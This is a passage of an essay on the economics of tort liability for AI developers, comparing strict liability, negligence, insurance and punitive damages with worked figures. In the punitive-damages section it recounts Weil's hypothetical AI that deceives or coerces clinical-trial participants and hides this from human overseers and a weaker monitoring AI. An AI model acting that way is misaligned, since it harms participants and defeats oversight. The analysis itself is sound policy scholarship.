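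A strictly liable factory has no reason to do this, because it pays for its pollution at either level of output. The problem arises under negligence when more activity would trigger a duty to take a precaution that costs more than the extra activity is worth to the injurer. The usual result that negligence encourages too much activity still holds, but because of this exception, courts can't assume that negligence always has that effect.

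### When harm accumulates

In *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care*, Daughety and Reinganum (2013) study products whose expected harm rises faster than the amount a customer consumes. Their examples include painkillers, fish that contains mercury, and X-rays. The best level of care by the maker and the best amount for customers to consume then depend on each other.

Suppose a painkiller costs 2 per pill to make. A patient's first pill of the day is worth 10, the second 7 and the third 6. The expected harm is 1 from one pill, 4 from two and 9 from three. The third pill is worth 6 but costs 2 to make and adds 5 to expected harm, so the patient should stop at two.

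Under strict liability, competing makers would include the average harm in the price. If patients took three pills a day, the average harm would be 3 per pill and the price would be 5. A patient would buy the third pill because it is worth 6 to them and the maker would pay for any injury. A patient who understood the risk and had to bear it would stop at two. A court could treat taking the third pill as contributory negligence, but it would need to know the right dose.

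When the maker has market power, leaving the harm with customers leads it to spend too much on care for the amount it sells. At two pills a day, the expected harm averages 2 per pill, but the second pill adds 3. An informed patient will pay 3 less for that second pill, and if the maker charges one price for all its pills, it gets 3 less for each of them. That exceeds the average harm of 2, so reducing the danger is worth more to the maker than to society.

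Daughety and Reinganum find that under strict liability with a contributory negligence defence, both the maker and the customer take the right care for whatever amount the maker sells. A maker with market power will still sell too little, but if another agency corrects that, for example with a subsidy, the maker's care will also move towards the best level. The court needs to know what a careful customer would do, but not how much of the product people should consume.

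Care and activity can also interact because some precautions cost the same however often the injurer uses them. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *A revised model of unilateral accidents*, relax the usual assumptions about precautions and harm to allow for such interactions. They show that a court that undervalues harm can cause too little activity or too much care, although one might expect the opposite.

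A court that awards less than the full harm could cause too much care when a safety device has a fixed cost. Suppose a haulier's first trip is worth 20 and the next three are worth 6 each. Each trip causes expected harm of 8, and a device costing 1.5 in total would reduce this to 7 per trip. If damages equal the harm, the haulier makes one trip and rightly doesn't buy the device, which would save only 1. If damages are half the harm, the haulier makes all four trips. The device now saves it 0.5 on each, or 2 in all, so the haulier buys it, though it wouldn't be worth buying for the right number of trips.

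With different figures, low damages can reduce activity. Suppose the first trip is worth 12, the next three are worth 4 each, and a device costing 16 would cut the expected harm per trip from 10 to 1. With full damages, the haulier buys the device and makes four trips, for a gain of 24 − 4 − 16 = 4. Without the device it would make one trip and gain only 2. If courts award half the harm, the haulier gains 12 − 5 = 7 from one trip without the device, but only 24 − 2 − 16 = 6 from four trips with it. It therefore does not buy the device and makes only one trip, because the other three are worth making only with the device.

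## Injurers who cannot pay or do not know the risk

Even if courts award full damages, an injurer may pay less than the harm it causes because it does not have the money. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person who has $30,000 and could do $100,000 of harm. To that person, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

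If an injurer's assets, y, are less than the harm, h, it can lose only y in an accident. Under strict liability it therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)y, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. The poorer the injurer is, the less it spends on care, and below some level of assets it spends nothing. It also does too much of the activity, because it bears only part of the expected harm.

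Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under negligence. In the haulier example, moderate care costs 3 per trip and cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, moderate care saves the haulier 6% of its assets on average, so it is worthwhile only if the haulier has assets of at least 50. Under negligence, a haulier that takes due care is not liable, so care saves it the full 10% and assets of 30 are enough.

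| Haulier's assets | Choice under strict liability | Social gain | Choice under negligence | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Moderate care, 2 trips | 7 | Moderate care, 4 trips | 3 |
| 60 | Moderate care, 3 trips | 6 | Moderate care, 4 trips | 3 |
| 45 | No care, 3 trips | −3 | Moderate care, 4 trips | 3 |
| 15 | No care, 5 trips | −17 | No care, 5 trips | −17 |

In the table, the haulier has the same amount to lose on every trip, and care costs it effort, not money. If care costs money instead, a haulier that would go bankrupt after an accident pays for care partly with money that its victim would have received. Care is then cheaper for the haulier, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that injurers may take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the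 general preference for negligence, and distinguish injurers who can't pay from those whose victims don't sue. Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages in the cases that victims do bring, but higher damages have no effect on an injurer that can't pay the original sum.

The problem is worst for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor's core. If the shell would only reduce the damage from an accident that would bankrupt the owner anyway, the owner gains nothing from building it. Ramakrishnan describes an AI developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. A strictly liable developer will choose the more profitable release, because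 it would lose everything in either disaster.

### A $5 billion developer and a $200 billion harm

In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example to argue that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer might go bankrupt. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can adopt a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars.

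| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer adopts only the basic one. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk.

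This is right about the advanced regime. If a court treats that regime as due care, the developer can comply for $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to spend with the basic regime. The developer doesn't need to be sure of the standard. If a jury would certainly find the basic regime careless, the developer will choose the advanced regime as long as it thinks a jury is more than 60% likely to find the advanced regime careful.

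The conclusion doesn't hold for the comprehensive regime. With no safeguards at all, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million to avoid liability. No liability rule limited to the developer's assets will change this. If the developer adopts the comprehensive regime, negligence spares it the remaining $5 million of expected damages that it would owe under strict liability, but that saving is far too small to affect the decision.

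Negligence would lose its advantage here if the court applied the Hand formula correctly. The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so the court should require it. The developer would then prefer to be negligent and would choose the basic regime, as it does under strict liability. To get the advanced regime, the court would have to deliberately set due care below the best level, and for that it would need to know what the developer is worth as well as what each regime does.

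A richer developer would take more care even if its assets fell well short of the whole harm. On these figures, it would obey a standard requiring the comprehensive regime if it had $30 billion, and would choose that regime under strict liability if it had $37.5 billion.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Requiring injurers to buy liability insurance is one way to put more money at stake. They often won't buy it by choice, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, that part would be seven-tenths. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer that can't pay for the harm buys no insurance, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets are large enough.

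Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has more reason to ask whether the activity is worthwhile. Insurance can also encourage care if the insurer can see it. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save an uninsured person $100 in expected losses and an insured person $500 in premiums.

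If the AI developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer could tell which safety regime the developer used, a fair premium would equal the expected harm under that regime. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million including the premium. But if the insurer couldn't tell which regime was in use, a fully insured developer would gain nothing from safeguards and would install none. An insurer that foresaw this would charge $4 billion.

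Even partial insurance can weaken incentives when insurers can't observe care. One reason is that the insurer pays part of any loss. Shavell points out that paying the premium also leaves the injurer with less to lose. Someone who has $200,000 and pays a $30,000 premium can lose only the remaining $170,000 in a disaster that exceeds the cover, and so has less reason to prevent it.

Compulsory insurance therefore shifts the job of judging care from a court to an insurer, which has its own money at stake and can inspect the injurer before anything goes wrong. This may be an improvement, but precautions that neither the court nor the insurer can observe remain a problem.

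Insurers also limit how much they will cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion. If the law required the developer to have $15 billion in cover and assets combined, and the insurer could observe the safeguards, the developer's expected costs would be $160 million with the basic regime, $125 million with the advanced one and $215 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would therefore move up from the basic regime to the advanced one.

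*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its system only if an insurer agreed to cover the risk or investors put up enough capital. Weil rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators must insure themselves up to a limit but are not liable beyond it. Such a cap may suit a law meant mainly to compensate victims, but it gives developers no reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

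The law could instead require injurers to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell compares this with compulsory insurance, using an activity that causes harm of 100 with a probability of 10%, however much care people take. The activity is worth 15 to a third of people and 5 to everyone else, so only the first group should take it up. But anyone with assets below 50 expects to lose less than 5, and so will take it up even if it is worth only 5 to them. Requiring assets of at least 50 stops this, but it also excludes poorer people to whom the activity is worth 15. If people must have full insurance instead, which costs 10, anyone with at least 10 can afford to take part, and only those who value the activity at 15 will want to.

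Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, the asset requirement may be better, because it doesn't weaken the incentive to take care for those who meet it. In the AI example, a strictly liable developer would need $37.5 billion in assets before it chose the comprehensive regime. An asset requirement of that amount would exclude every developer with less, however valuable its model.

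Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company, and threatening people with prison, which can deter people who have no more money to lose. A regulator could also order the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, but it would need to know that the regime existed and was worth its cost. A developer that complied would still have no reason to count the remaining $200 million of expected harm when deciding whether to release the model.

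### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

A court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been much worse. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court awards them a total of $10 million in compensation and finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk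 is $2 billion, so the court awards each participant another $20 million.

These figures give the developer the right incentive only if each deployment like this one leads, on average, to one such lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a risk valued at $2 billion. To make up the difference, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the largest insurance policy Weil mentions.

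The same difficulty arises for the developer with $5 billion. Suppose that for every $200 billion catastrophe there are a hundred smaller failures with the same cause, and that each safety regime reduces both in the same proportion. Punitive damages for each smaller failure should then be $2 billion. The developer can pay that, and will choose the comprehensive regime. But if there are only ten smaller failures for each catastrophe, the damages for each should be $20 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. The scheme needs at least forty smaller failures for each catastrophe, because the catastrophe would cost forty times what the developer owns.

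Current law presents other obstacles. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits make them reluctant to award many times the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, and notes that some precedents allow high multiples.

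Somebody must also estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil accepts that this is very hard, but says regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury would make its estimate later than regulators do, with evidence of how the system had failed. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that experts for each side would testify about the risk, and that juries need not be right in every case. If their errors are not biased in one direction, developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount.

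A court needs less information to make this estimate than to apply a negligence standard. It needs to know how dangerous the deployment was, but not what every alternative would have cost or achieved. However, the court can give a developer credit only for precautions the court can detect. A precaution that prevents catastrophes but not smaller failures won't reduce the award if the jury has no way of knowing about it, so the developer has no reason to pay for it. Under ordinary strict liability, by contrast, a solvent injurer benefits from an unseen precaution because the injurer has fewer accidents to pay for.

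Developers might also prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. For example, a developer could add a check on consent forms in clinical trials without making its system any less deceptive. Weil proposes varying punitive damages according to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The award should be high if measures that prevent one also tend to prevent the other, and low if a cheap patch would prevent only the smaller harm, so that the developer gains little extra from the patch.

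This avoids rewarding the wrong precautions, but it doesn't make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk unless some other failure reveals that risk. It also requires the court to work out which precautions were available and what each would have done, the same questions that make negligence hard to apply. Weil concedes that liability may fail if the cheapest ways to prevent smaller harms do little to prevent large ones, or if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe, but sees no strong reason to expect either.

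### What the injurer has to know

Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know p(x), the relation between care and risk, but the injurer has to know it or find it out. An injurer that underestimates the risk behaves just like one that can't pay. A haulier with assets of 35 expects to lose 3.5 per trip if it takes no care. Moderate care would cost it 3 and leave an expected loss of 1.4, a total of 4.4, so it takes no care. A wealthy haulier that thinks every risk is 35% of its true size gets the same figures and also takes no care.

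Under negligence, both hauliers take moderate care if they know that the court requires it, because complying costs 3 and being careless seems to cost 3.5. Negligence also helps a haulier that thinks every risk is three times its true size. Under strict liability it will choose high care, just as it would if it carried explosives that tripled the harm. Under negligence it can take moderate care and owe no damages. A standard of due care lets injurers benefit from what the court knows, so the case for strict liability is strongest when injurers know more than courts do.

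In the AXRP interview, Weil argues that the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability leaves them to work that out. But Weil also says that even the leading companies don't yet know how to build safe systems. They can know more than a regulator and still badly underestimate the danger. For overconfident developers, Weil again proposes compulsory insurance, since a more cautious insurer would charge for risks that the developer doesn't believe in.

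A strictly liable injurer has a reason to learn how dangerous its activity is. Suppose the haulier buys a new type of lorry that is equally likely to be as dangerous as its old ones or only a tenth as dangerous. If it can't find out which, its best choice is moderate care, which costs 3 per trip and leaves expected harm of 2.2, for a total of 5.2. If it knew, it would take moderate care with a dangerous lorry, at a total cost of 7, and no care with a safe one, at a total cost of 1. Those average 4, so the haulier would pay up to 1.2 per trip for a test, which is also the test's value to society.

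Liability can also discourage testing, because the results may become evidence. Shavell notes that under negligence, a firm that investigates a risk may give a court proof that the firm could have reduced it. Ramakrishnan expects this to be a serious problem with AI developers, because knowing of a danger could expose them to punitive damages. Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence that the company knew of the danger could still lead a jury to award much higher damages.

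### Laboratory tests

Economists can't easily observe how much care people take in ordinary life, so some have tested liability rules in the laboratory. In Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), subjects chose how much to spend on reducing the probability of an accident, knowing that they would be liable for the harm under either strict liability or negligence. The accidents had no actual victims and only cost the subjects money.

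In theory, subjects should have taken the same care under strict liability and negligence. According to a review by McAdams (1998), strictly liable subjects at first spent too much on care and later too little, while subjects under negligence stayed closer to the best level.

A possible explanation is that strict liability gives people confusing feedback. They pay for care every time, and a run without accidents can make it look wasteful. A haulier that takes no care still has a 35% chance of making ten trips without an accident. Subjects under negligence have a standard to follow, so they don't need to work out how much care to take from whether accidents happen.

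Another experiment varied how precisely subjects knew the probability of an accident. They could spend money to reduce the harm and could also buy insurance. When the probability was vague, subjects under negligence still spent the socially best amount on reducing harm, whether they liked or disliked that kind of uncertainty, but strict liability did not give them the right incentives. This supports the theoretical worry about injurers who don't know the risk.

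Negligence doesn't always do better than strict liability in the laboratory, however. In an experiment where injurers could not always compensate the people they harmed, the two rules were equally effective, and both were better than no liability. In a later experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter, the risk depended on the care taken by both the injurer and the victim. McAdams reports that the results mostly agreed with the theory, although negligence worked better when the court also considered the victim's carelessness.

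Liability may also affect behaviour through people's sense of what they owe one another. In *Laws and Norms*, participants chose between actions that could benefit them at a stranger's expense. Some faced no law, some faced strict liability, and others had to pay only if the harmful action caused a net loss to society. In one version, enforcement was too weak to deter a purely selfish person. Both liability rules made participants more considerate, and the results suggest strict liability had the larger effect.

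Who receives the money can also affect how much care injurers take. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2024) reports experiments in which subjects took less care when they faced fines than when they faced damages, if the fines went to a good cause. Standard theory predicts that a fine and equal damages will lead to the same care. Making injurers pay the state instead of their victims would in theory give both sides the right incentives, but it might make injurers less careful in practice.

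Guerra and Parisi consider the evidence still too scant to support the theory's predictions. The experiments are also a poor guide to catastrophes, since subjects who make a mistake lose a little money and can try again. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has a 37% chance of releasing a hundred such models without a disaster with the basic regime, and a 90% chance with the comprehensive one. A developer could therefore learn little from even a hundred safe releases about whether its precautions were good enough.

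## Defining harm instead of defining conduct

Anyone who favours strict liability because evaluators know too little about good conduct is relying on an argument like this one:

1. Injurers know better than the evaluator how to reduce the harm they cause.
2. The evaluator can recognise harm without judging anyone's conduct.
3. The evaluator can find out who caused the harm and how large it was.
4. The evaluator charges the injurer that amount, and the injurer responds to the charge.
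5. Therefore, the evaluator does not need to define correct conduct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The premise that injurers respond properly to the charge fails if they can't pay it or misjudge the risk. The premises about harm, its cause and its size have had less attention, and they are harder to defend than they look.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) supports the claim about knowledge. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed, local and changing information they would need to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. Dickinson says they should mostly leave AI to general law, because "Harm is still harm." But general law includes negligence, so this is more an argument against special statutes for AI than for strict liability.

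Rizzo made the case for strict liability itself in a 1980 article. According to a summary, *The Economics of Strict Liability*, Rizzo thinks courts will never know enough to make accident law efficient. Under strict liability, they don't have to work out what was foreseeable, what the social costs were, or who could have avoided the accident more cheaply. They only have to find that the defendant "proximally" caused the damage, though the outcome then depends heavily on what "proximally" means.

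### When to charge for harm

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) offers a rule for when an evaluator should rely on this argument. The article defines a price as money people must pay for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden, according to the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 roundup of recent readings. A parking meter charges a price, while a fine for blocking a fire exit is a sanction. Cooter treats strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

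A sanction creates a jump in cost at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. The jump is usually more than enough to keep people on the permitted side, so moving the line affects their behavior more than changing the size of the penalty does. A price has no such jump, so people respond to its amount.

The haulier example shows why this matters when courts make mistakes. As before, no care, moderate care and high care cost the haulier 0, 3 and 7 per trip and leave accident risks of 10%, 4% and 2%, and a court applying negligence requires moderate care. Suppose courts misjudge the harm, which is actually 100.

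| Damages for harm of 100 | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | Moderate |
| 100 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 250 | High | Moderate |

If damages are set too low, at 40, a strictly liable haulier expects to pay 4 if it takes no care and 3 + 1.6 = 4.6 if it takes moderate care, so it takes none. If they are set too high, at 250, high care costs it 7 + 5 = 12 and moderate care costs it 3 + 10 = 13, so it takes high care. Under negligence, moderate care costs only 3 and is the cheapest choice in both cases. A mistake about due care, by contrast, can mislead a haulier under negligence but makes no difference to one that is strictly liable.

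Cooter therefore recommends prices if officials can measure the harm in particular cases but don't know the best conduct, and sanctions if they know the best conduct but can't measure the harm. If they could learn either, they should choose the instrument whose information costs less to obtain. The strength of the numbered argument therefore depends on what officials can find out. It is strong for a chemical leak, where a court can count the ruined crops but may know little about valves. It doesn't help with a chatbot that makes its users lonelier, if officials can neither measure the harm nor say how the chatbot should behave.

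Cooter also thinks that people shouldn't be allowed to commit some kinds of misconduct, whatever they pay. *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System* (De Geest, 2014) discusses Alex Raskolnikov's later version of this idea, which sets apart "irredeemably inefficient" acts. De Geest suggests that this may improve on Cooter's distinction, because it classifies acts by what they are instead of by the best remedy for them. If an act always does more harm than good, the evaluator already knows that the correct conduct is not to do it, so charging for the harm saves the evaluator little work.

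In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed another way to spare courts from weighing costs and benefits. A court would ask only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would bear the loss. If one party was better placed to make the comparison and the other to act on it, the court would have to weigh one advantage against the other.

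They illustrate the problem with a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under a negligence rule where a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer may do nothing because it expects the victim to spend the $50. Nobody is hurt, but prevention costs $45 more than it should. A court that put the loss on the injurer from the start would avoid this waste without needing to know what the $5 precaution was.

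If a diagnostic model misreads a scan, a court using this test decides whether the developer or the hospital was better placed to compare testing the model on more scans with having a radiologist check the result. It doesn't have to decide whether either party should have taken its precaution. Deciding who was better placed is easier, but it isn't trivial, and Rizzo lists it among the questions that courts can't reliably answer.

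### Losses that count

One person's actions can cause another a loss that the law doesn't recognise as harm. Suppose a new bakery sells loaves for 3, and its rival, which used to charge 4, matches the price. The rival earns 1 less on each loaf and its customers save 1. These cancel out, so if the new bakery had to pay for its rival's losses, it would be paying for a harm that society hasn't suffered. Courts don't ordinarily make firms pay for losses caused by this kind of competition.

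A court may well hold a new bakery liable for a rival's lost sales if the new bakery won its customers by spreading a false rumour about rats in the rival's kitchen. The rival's accounts could look the same if the new bakery had competed fairly, so the court has to know how it behaved to tell whether the loss counts as harm.

Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for AI. American negligence law is more reluctant to compensate people for economic or emotional injuries than for physical ones. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend a developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person does when committing a serious wrong.

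An evaluator can avoid the problem by listing the harms that count. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a law on defective products, lets people claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for professional purposes, and for the loss of data, unless they use it for professional purposes at all. If a faulty program wipes a photographer's files, the directive covers the family pictures but not the work for clients.

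A list like this is easy to apply without judging conduct, but a firm has no reason under the directive to count the losses the list leaves out, even though they are just as real. In the haulier example, omitting 60 of every 100 in harm would have the same effect as awarding damages of 40.

### The baseline

Whether someone has suffered a harm also depends on what we compare their situation with. Suppose a model helps doctors treat 100 patients with a dangerous disease that is curable if diagnosed correctly. Without the model, 20 patients would have died. With it, 12 die. The model saves 11 of those 20, but its mistakes kill three people who would otherwise have lived. With a rival's model, only ten patients would have died.

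| Comparison | Deaths the developer might have to pay for |
|---|---|
| A correct diagnosis for every patient | 12 |
| What would have happened to each patient without the model | 3 |
| The total number of deaths with the rival's model | 2 |
| The total number of deaths without the model | None (there are eight fewer) |

A court would normally ask whether each patient who died would have survived without the model, and so would make the developer pay for three deaths. This is sensible if the developer can charge for the eleven lives the model saves. If it can't, it may withdraw a model that saves a net eight lives in every hundred cases, because it has to pay for the deaths and isn't paid for the lives saved.

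The other comparisons assume more about what the developer owed its users. Charging the developer for 12 deaths implies that patients were entitled to perfect diagnosis. Charging it for two implies that it should have built a product as good as the best one on sale. Under the European Union's directive, however, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

Whether a refusal counts as harm also depends on the baseline. A patient might ask a model about a dangerous symptom, get no answer, and die when an answer would have saved them. The developer has left the patient no worse off than they would have been without the model, but worse off than if the model had answered. An evaluator that penalises bad answers but never refusals has chosen a baseline that favours refusing.

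### Who caused the harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that we can't decide who should pay for a harm by asking who caused it, because both sides did. In one of his examples, a confectioner had run machinery for years without disturbing the doctor next door. The doctor then built a consulting room against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen, and the noise made the room hard to use. The problem arose only because the machinery and the consulting room were side by side. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner.

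The paradigm of reciprocity in Fletcher (1972), *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, offers a way to answer Coase without weighing the value of sweets against the value of medicine. Under this paradigm, liability depends on how much risk each party imposes on the other and whether either has an excuse. The confectioner is the injurer because he disturbs the doctor, who doesn't disturb him. This works fairly well for noise, floods and explosions, but it is less helpful when harm reaches the victim through the actions of several people, as most harm from AI models does.

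Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steals the contents of a crypto wallet. Another model makes it much easier to send emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to more computers. A university carelessly adapts a copy of a third model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. In each case the harm would not have happened without the developer's model, but Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would find that insufficient to hold the developer liable.

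American courts have drawn similar limits for other businesses, even under negligence. They have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. The current Restatement suggests that judges should consider public policy before letting a jury decide whether a striking roadside display carelessly distracted drivers, since such displays are ordinary. These limits depend on the view that selling cars and putting up displays are acceptable. If a court excuses the programming tutor's developer for the same reason, it is judging the developer's conduct, even if it calls the issue causation.

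A defender of strict liability could accept this consequence and make the developer pay anyway, because thieves often can't pay and the developer may be able to detect users who are planning a theft. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general-purpose model can be misused in more ways than its developer can foresee, and insurers may not want to cover them. The developer can always reduce its bill by having the model teach less, which would be a loss to all its honest users.

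When several firms contribute to a harm, the court must also decide how much each should pay. Suppose one developer builds a model and a second adapts it, with an expected harm of 100. The original developer could prevent all of it for 60, and the second could do so for 90. If a court would split the damages equally, each firm saves only 50 by acting alone, so neither acts. If the original developer bears the whole loss, it spends the 60. The firms could also agree to contribute 30 each, if they can identify each other and settle the terms before anything goes wrong. To assign the loss correctly, a court has to know something about what each firm could have done, although it still doesn't need to specify the safeguard.

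### How far the consequences go

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere and a patient dies on the longer journey. The patient's small firm then closes, and its landlord loses rent. To have the right incentive, the developer should on average pay for all the real losses. But some of the later losses may be offset by gains to other people, such as competitors who take over the firm's customers, and at some point nobody can trace the consequences any further.

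An evaluator could count only a fixed set of harms, such as physical injuries that occur within a year. It wouldn't have to judge conduct to apply this rule, but the developer would ignore all other harms. Courts often use foreseeability instead, which is more flexible but requires them to decide what a developer could reasonably have expected. To decide that, they need some of the knowledge they would need under negligence.

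The evaluator must then put a value on what people have lost. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 million and would save one life on average. A developer that expects to pay $5 million for a death won't buy it, and one that expects to pay $10 million will. If courts measured a death by lost earnings alone, developers would have little reason to protect retired people.

This is a difficult ethical judgment, but it doesn't require any knowledge of AI. A legislature could set one figure for every kind of accident and let engineers decide which safeguards are worth their cost given that figure. Here the numbered argument works as its supporters intend, because the evaluator avoids the technical decisions and makes only a decision about values. The Hand formula would require that decision too, since it also needs a figure for the size of the injury.

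### Persuasion, defamation and dangerous information

With a broken leg, a court can see the injury before it asks how anyone behaved. Other injuries are harder to separate from conduct.

Suppose two chatbots each persuade a user to give $1,000 to the same charity. One accurately describes the charity's work, and the other invents a dying child. In both cases, the user is $1,000 poorer and the charity is $1,000 richer. If only the second user was harmed, it is because of how the chatbot persuaded them. Lies are easy to judge, but a chatbot could also flatter its users, choose moments when they are tired, or repeat a true appeal every day for a month. To decide whether any of this is harmful, an evaluator needs a standard of fair persuasion, which the size of the donation doesn't provide.

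Defamation has a clearer standard. If a chatbot reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, the restaurant may lose the same number of customers whether the report is true or false, but only a false report can be defamatory. A court can check the inspection record without knowing how developers train models to be accurate. The evaluator has to define correct output, but it can still leave the developer to work out how to produce it. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not make publishers and broadcasters liable for defamation without some degree of fault, so a court will sometimes have to judge the developer's conduct as well.

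True information can also lead to injury. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who truthfully tells a model that he is a lawyer researching AI liability. They discuss how a model might respond to a depressed person, and the model mentions the heights of nearby bridges. The lawyer then uses this information to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, although a court might well do so if the model had encouraged him to die.

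Everyone agrees that the lawyer's death is a harm and that the model's answer contributed to it. The dispute is over whether the developer should pay when the answer was reasonable. Ramakrishnan would still allow a claim in some of these cases, for example if the developer hadn't installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. This is a negligence test, and it comes in because we can't tell from the death alone whether the answer was one we want models to give.

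These cases limit the argument where a model's main effect is on what people believe, because the evaluator has to decide what the model may tell people before it can determine who has been harmed. They don't defeat the argument where the harm is an explosion, a poisoning or a crashed power grid.

### Defective products

Legal texts that impose strict liability on AI developers have to settle these questions, and the European Union's directive does so mainly through the word "defective". It will apply to products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, and one of its recitals treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). It doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

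An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions and foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release.

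During a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026, the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable as makers of other products are. They called for new AI liability rules to replace a proposal that the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The centre-right replied that the existing AI Act is enough.

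The charger is a good example because everyone knows that chargers shouldn't explode. It is much less clear how often people are entitled to expect a chatbot to be right about medicines. Suppose a model gives a million medical answers and 0.5% of them are wrong. If a court decided that people could expect an error rate no higher than 1%, the developer would owe nothing for any of the 5,000 wrong answers. Like an injurer who has met the standard of due care, it would have no reason to take the residual harm into account. If the court instead treated each wrong answer as a defect, the developer would be liable for the harm caused by all of them. The directive doesn't specify which approach is right.

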